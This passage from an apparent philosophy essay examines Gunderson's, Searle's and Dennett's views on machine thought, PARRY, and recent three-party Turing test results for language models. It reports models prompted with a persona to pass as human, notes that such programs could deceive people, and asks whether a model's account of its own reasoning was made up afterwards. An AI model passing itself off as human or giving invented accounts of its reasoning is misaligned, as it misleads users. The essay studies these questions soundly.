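The same entry names four important antecedents of Searle's argument, and Gunderson is not among them. The first is Leibniz's comparison of a thinking machine to a mill, where a visitor would find only parts pushing one another. The second is Turing's "paper machine", a set of written instructions that lets someone produce chess moves without knowing chess. The third is Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of artificial intelligence, and the fourth is a group of stories in which crowds do the work of a computer or a brain. The earliest, which Anatoly Mickevich published in 1961, describes 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium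 who pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.

Leaving Gunderson out seems reasonable, because the paper machine and the stadium contain people who carry out instructions without knowing what they are for, and the rock box contains no such person. Searle's reference list does not include Gunderson either, so no citation supports a claim of influence. Gunderson did read Searle, though, since PhilArchive, an online index of philosophy, lists his 1987 review of Searle's book *Minds, Brains, and Science*.

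### What a program can and cannot reproduce

By 1980 Gunderson had his own account of the limits of programming. In *Mentality and Machines* he distinguished program-receptive aspects of mind, which a program can reproduce, from program-resistant ones, which it cannot. Daniel Dennett, in *Brainstorms* (1978), gives recognizing things and proving theorems as examples of program-receptive aspects, and pains, itches, mental images and yearnings as examples of program-resistant ones. Gunderson was still using the distinction in 1981, in a commentary on a program that imitated a paranoid patient. He kept all the original essays in the 1985 edition of *Mentality and Machines* and added a long postscript.

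Searle rejected any such line. He wrote that pain and love, which people sometimes say would be especially hard to give a computer, are "neither harder nor easier than cognition or anything else". In his view, a computer can simulate all of them but cannot duplicate any. His position is more sweeping than Gunderson's, which allows a program to capture some parts of the mind before running into difficulty with others.

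Gunderson thought the line marked more than what nobody had yet managed to program, because we know about ourselves and others in different ways. The way I know that I suppose there are gophers in Minnesota is quite unlike the way I might find out that Dennett supposes it. He thought a theory or a machine built from what anyone can observe would leave out the first-person side. A complex control system might deserve to be called "he", "she" or "it", but would be "never an *I* or a *me* to me".

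Dennett agreed that there was a long way to go from belief to pain, and suggested that the two differ because belief has no characteristic feel. Someone may feel relieved or smug on coming to believe something, but those feelings are not the belief. If that is right, the distinction reflects a real difference between mental states and not just the date at which Gunderson drew it. Gunderson may not have accepted this explanation. In 1993 he published a short commentary entitled "On behalf of phenomenological parity for the attitudes", where "attitudes" are states such as belief and desire.

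Dennett also thought the program-receptive abilities were "the first step in accounting for the program-resistant features". The next step was to give a system special authority about itself. Suppose Smith's brain controls his behaviour through a rich inner state that includes an instruction to report "I see a man approaching". Smith can be wrong about the man, and even about most of what is going on inside himself. But if he says what he means to say, his report cannot misstate what he was about to report. Dennett proposed that this modest infallibility is necessary and sufficient for having an inner life.

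He admitted that he had used "a cheap trick" to secure the infallibility, defining the reported state so that a sincere report must match it. The proposal is clever, but it is hard to see why authority about what one means to say should make anything hurt. Dennett (1978) made more progress on pain itself. *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* draws a flow chart of the human pain system, with one pathway for locating and describing a pain and an older one for its awfulness. This division helps to explain why patients on morphine often say that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. Programmers could presumably copy many of these functions, such as the way a good film distracts us from a headache. So not all of pain is program-resistant, and Gunderson would have to draw his line within it, with the felt hurt on the program-resistant side.

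If he drew the line there, no program could prove him wrong, because each new one would demonstrate only more performance. That protects the distinction from the charge of being out of date, but it also means we could never tell from a machine's performance whether it had crossed the line.

### The exchange with Hauser

Gunderson returned to Searle's themes in a 1990 essay, "Consciousness and Intentionality: Robots with and without the Right Stuff". In 1994 he took part in an exchange in *Behavior and Philosophy* that shows where he and Searle disagreed.

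In *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, Larry Hauser (1994) began with Searle's account of action, in which I raise my arm only if my intention causes the movement. My arm may also go up because a doctor lifts it or because I have a seizure. Hauser pointed out that we make the same distinction with robots. A technician may lift the robot's arm, a short circuit may jerk it upwards, or the robot may raise it. So either robots have intentions, or intention is not what distinguishes acting from merely moving.

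Searle might answer that a robot acts only in the weak sense in which the wind uproots a tree. Hauser argued that robots act in a stronger sense, because they do things under one description and not under another. A person who switches on a light may alert a prowler without meaning to. Similarly, Hauser's computer sends a current east whenever it starts his printer, because the printer happens to stand to the east. But the program is for starting the printer, and it would still do so if he moved the printer to the west. Hauser thought that computers act voluntarily, as children and animals do, and that this is enough for some share in the mental. He did not claim that they act deliberately, with full legal and moral responsibility.

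Gunderson (1994), in *Movements, Actions, the Internal, & Hauser Robots*, agreed with Hauser against Searle that such machines really detect and calculate, but denied that this shows they have minds. Given our intuitive conviction that the machines lack consciousness, he thought their performance shows instead that such acts are "dementalizable". Something can perform them without the mental properties they seem to indicate, like the steam drill that digs without muscles.

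Hauser (1994) replied in *Propositional Actitudes* that a machine's performance gives us good initial grounds for crediting it with mental properties. He found appeals to consciousness "empirically too vexed and theoretically too ill connected" to override those grounds.

Maxwell was right to ask how much a conviction is worth. The commentary printed before his cites Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, who was sure in 1636 that animals have no knowledge of the sounds they hear. Few people would now take Mersenne's certainty as evidence. Gunderson also needs a reason to think that detecting or calculating without consciousness isn't mental at all. Searle at least stated the missing premise, although he couldn't prove it.

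Still, Gunderson's position is the most natural one about simple machines, since we can accept that a pocket calculator calculates without concluding that it has a mind. Searle came close to saying this in 1980, when he wrote that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities but no intentionality". Hauser's argument is a greater threat when a machine can do more and better explain what it is doing, because Gunderson then has to rely more on the bare conviction that it isn't conscious.

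## What Gunderson's objections say about language models that pass

Gunderson wrote about PARRY, a program that did well in something like Turing's game. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group developed it at Stanford in the early 1970s, and it played a paranoid patient in typed interviews with doctors.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The program searched each sentence the doctor typed for word patterns that its designers had classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You belong in a hospital" counted as malevolent. Insults raised a variable called anger, threats raised one called fear, and a third, mistrust, rose with both. The program picked a ready-made reply from a list suited to the topic and the levels of the three variables. If it recognized nothing, it might ask what the doctor meant or change the subject.

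In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...?*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview a real patient and the program by teletype, without telling them that one was a program. They sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. Computer scientists might have a better idea of what a program can't do, so Colby and Hilf also asked 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong.

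Guessing would have produced much the same results, but this test was easier than Turing's. The judges could only read, so they could not follow up a suspicious answer. Colby and Hilf calculated that, with a sample of only 41, as many as 66.5 per cent of all psychiatrists might have been able to tell the difference. A paranoid patient is also relatively easy to imitate, because a doctor may take an evasive or irrelevant reply for a symptom. When one interviewer asked why people stared, the program's reply was "What about my looks?" Colby and Hilf expected the program to fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing.

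Gunderson's commentary on Colby's work appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1981, with a title that included the phrase "drop rocks on Turing's toes again". The toe-stepping parody applies well to Colby's program PARRY. PARRY had many more responses than the rock box, but people had written them all in advance, and it could play only one part.

In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1975), Colby had already granted that indistinguishable behaviour doesn't show that the same mechanisms are at work, calling this "so true as to be an A-I truism". He also accepted that PARRY knew too little to be a model of a whole person. But he disputed the suggestion that the ready-made replies alone explained PARRY's performance. Psychiatrists had rated interviews for disordered thought on a scale from 0 to 9. Patients averaged 2.99 and PARRY 3.78, while a version that chose replies at random averaged 5.94.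 The rules for choosing a reply therefore mattered, and the rock box has nothing like them, but these rules still only chose among sentences that people had written.

### Language models in the three-party test

A large language model has no such list. It is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trained further to converse. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested several of these models in the standard game. The interrogator exchanged messages with the person and the program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The players were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They completed 1,023 games.

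Some models received only a short written prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and gave them background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, provided a check on whether the interrogators were paying attention.

| System | Instructions | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
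|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Short prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Short prompt | 21% |

Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would choose the program half the time. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person significantly more often than that. LLaMa did better than chance with the Prolific group, but its 45 per cent among the students was not significantly different from chance.

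Not everyone has found that models pass. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) ran a three-player game with GPT-4 and no time limit, and only one participant took the model for the person. Temtsin suggested that short time limits might explain other people's positive results. Jones and Bergen have since run 396 fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. These results make the time limit a less likely explanation, at least for these newer models with this persona. Results might still differ in hour-long games with an expert interrogator.

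The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, which makes Purtill's complaint that the game is a battle of wits between the questioner and the programmer relevant again. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that without any a model would lose simply by admitting it was an AI. This seems a good enough answer to Purtill, because the prompt describes a character but the model still has to work out how that character would answer a stranger's question about lunch.

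They are less convincing when they argue that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. How demanding this comparison is depends on the interrogator. The reasons interrogators gave most often concerned style, such as typing errors, and a model that gets the style right can beat a real person on that. Gunderson's rock box also competes directly against a woman's foot, but its success doesn't make it any better at imitating.

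### What the models do inside

Recent writers on language models mention Gunderson mostly in passing. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), a paper on an earlier two-player experiment, lists his 1964 article in its references. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), Rapaport cites the 1985 edition of *Mentality and Machines* for the remark that "Can machines think?" is not a yes-or-no question. Gunderson died before these models existed, so applying his arguments to them is extrapolation.

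Gunderson's point about method would apply fully to a language model that was a lookup machine, but a model can't be a complete one. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Block roughly estimated that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, which is nearly 2,500 for every parameter, and that counts only the first sentence of a conversation. A model that replies sensibly to most of these sentences must be using what they have in common.

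That leaves plenty of room for memorized phrases and shortcuts. Jones and Bergen mention the worry that models rely on these to do well on fixed benchmarks, and they see the Turing test as better in this respect because an interrogator can change the subject and press on a weak point. But a system can generalize without thinking, as a pocket calculator does when it adds two numbers that nobody has added before.

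People who want to play down language models usually say that they only predict the next word. Rapaport accepts "super-autocomplete" as a first approximation. But this describes a model's task and leaves its method mostly unspecified. One program might predict the end of a sum by recalling similar sums, and another by adding. Gunderson would presumably want to know which method a model uses, and that is hard to find out. As Rapaport notes, researchers can read the program of an older, rule-based system much more easily than they can read a neural network. In the toe-stepping game, anyone can look behind the wall and see the electric eye. Someone who opens up a language model finds billions of numbers, and needs a further theory to judge whether computing with them amounts to thinking. Until there is such a theory, we can't use Gunderson's principle that method matters to decide whether these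 models think.

Rapaport thinks we can judge a machine intelligent without looking inside it. Like Moor, he points out that we judge other people this way, and a judge in the Turing test sees only the output. If a model met every criterion of a sceptical expert by "donkey work", he says, then donkey work would be sufficient. Block's lookup machine is an awkward case for this view, because it would satisfy the expert in any typed conversation by pure donkey work. Rapaport could accept that the machine is intelligent, or he could dismiss the case because nobody can build such a machine. The second answer looks better, but he would have to give up the claim that any form of donkey work would be sufficient.

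Turing may have cared more about method than Gunderson supposed. Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that arranging a machine's education so that it automatically took on a planned structure would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. On this reading, the rock box, PARRY and the lookup machine are all ineligible, and Turing had conceded Gunderson's main point before Gunderson made it.

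This attractive reading doesn't fit the 1950 paper very well. In it, Turing described a machine "programmed for playing the game" that would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator. The rule would also be a problem for Gonçalves's own view that language models now pass. The models learned English from examples, as Turing hoped a machine might, but the ones that won in Jones and Bergen's tests needed instructions on how to seem human.

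### What else the models can do

Stevenson answered the vacuum cleaner objection by arguing that a good player of the game must have many abilities. Jones and Bergen's interrogators did not test most of those abilities. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the games, asked about things like opinions, emotions and humour in half of the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Stevenson was right that the game lets interrogators test many abilities, but the language models' wins are mainly evidence of skill at casual chat.

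Showing more ability could even have made a model lose the game. Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they chose a witness as human because it didn't know something, so answering every question correctly would have helped them identify the model.

The evidence of range comes from outside the test, and there is now a great deal of it. General-purpose language models write working software and prove theorems that nobody had proved before, which is what the customer in Gunderson's story was asking for. In one respect this is better evidence than a conversation, because it doesn't depend on fooling anyone. People can run the software to see whether it works, and other people or programs can check the proofs.

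A defender of Gunderson could object that software, proofs and conversation all consist of symbols, whereas thinking also includes perceiving and handling things. This objection applies to a model that handles only text, but not to one that also works from images or controls a robot. The defender could add, as Rapaport does, that the models' answers are still not trustworthy. That is a serious fault in a tool, but it doesn't show that the models aren't thinking, since people who make things up are still thinking.

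The steam drill suggests a stronger defence. On Gunderson's account, the drill's success showed only that digging tunnels didn't need muscles. In the same way, a model's proof might show only that proving theorems doesn't need thought. Gonçalves would recognize this as the AI effect, the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never required intelligence. He reports that Turing was at first happy to use chess as a test, but that Turing's critics dismissed chess as bound by rules and demanded a mastery of language. Gonçalves asks who would have said, before machines managed it, that learning and using language required no intelligence.

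We sometimes learn that a task takes less intelligence than we thought. Few people now believe that multiplying large numbers requires any, and they didn't change their minds just to avoid calling calculators intelligent. But someone who draws the same conclusion about chess, then conversation, then mathematics is left with a notion of thinking that has little to do with any of them. It would then be clearer to say what the machine is supposed to lack, which for Gunderson is most likely consciousness.

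### Talk about experience

Models that prove theorems don't count against Gunderson's view, because he classed theorem proving as program-receptive, meaning he thought a program could reproduce it. He classed pains and yearnings as program-resistant. Language models talk convincingly about how things feel, which might look like a counterexample. In Jones and Bergen's games, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine. They attribute this to the large amount of training text about experiences such as being in love or having the wind on one's face.

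This gives Gunderson a better argument than he had against Hauser, when he relied on our conviction that robots and computers aren't conscious. There is also a specific reason to discount what language models say about their feelings. Training on human descriptions of experience would teach a model to produce more of them whether or not it felt anything.

The same argument is weaker against the claim that the models understand. They also learned to write about mathematics from human writing, but a correct proof of a new theorem is itself a piece of mathematics, whoever or whatever wrote it, while a good description of the wind is not a feeling of wind. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) similarly distinguishes high task performance, and even some humanlike behaviour, from consciousness.

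None of this shows that language models are not conscious. Rapaport sees no generally accepted argument that any essential part of cognition is beyond computation, but he makes a possible exception for phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. He refers readers to recent work on that dispute by Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, among others. If Searle was right that minds depend on the physical powers of brains, running a better program will never be enough to make a model conscious. Functionalists think the right organization would be enough in any material. But that organization is internal, so even a functionalist could not settle the question by talking to the model. Whichever side is right, it is hard to judge whether a model is conscious without looking at how it works, as Gunderson insisted.

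### Taking a model to be intelligent

Rapaport thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a model to have it. He compares the Turing test to a television cooking contest, where the winner is whoever pleases the judges that day, and a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down an excellent dish. He calls judges of language models "credulous" when they chat with a model, or accept the AI-generated answer at the top of a page of search results, and treat it much as they would a knowledgeable person. "Incredulous" judges probe for weaknesses and find them. He thinks most of the public are already credulous judges, often without realizing that they are judging anything.

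He is surely right that the social effects don't depend on philosophers agreeing. Bad medical advice does the same harm whether or not the adviser was thinking. Jones and Bergen likewise point out that a program that can pass for a person in a short exchange could take over work that consists of such exchanges, or deceive people, even if it has no intelligence.

But Rapaport's own worry about trust also raises the question of how the models work. He discusses a case in which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about Vera T. Sós. The reply was that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport wonders whether this was the real reason or a story made up afterwards, like the explanations that some split-brain patients give for their odd behaviour. The reply sounds equally sensible either way, so Fortnow would need to know how the model chose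 the pronouns to tell whether to believe it.
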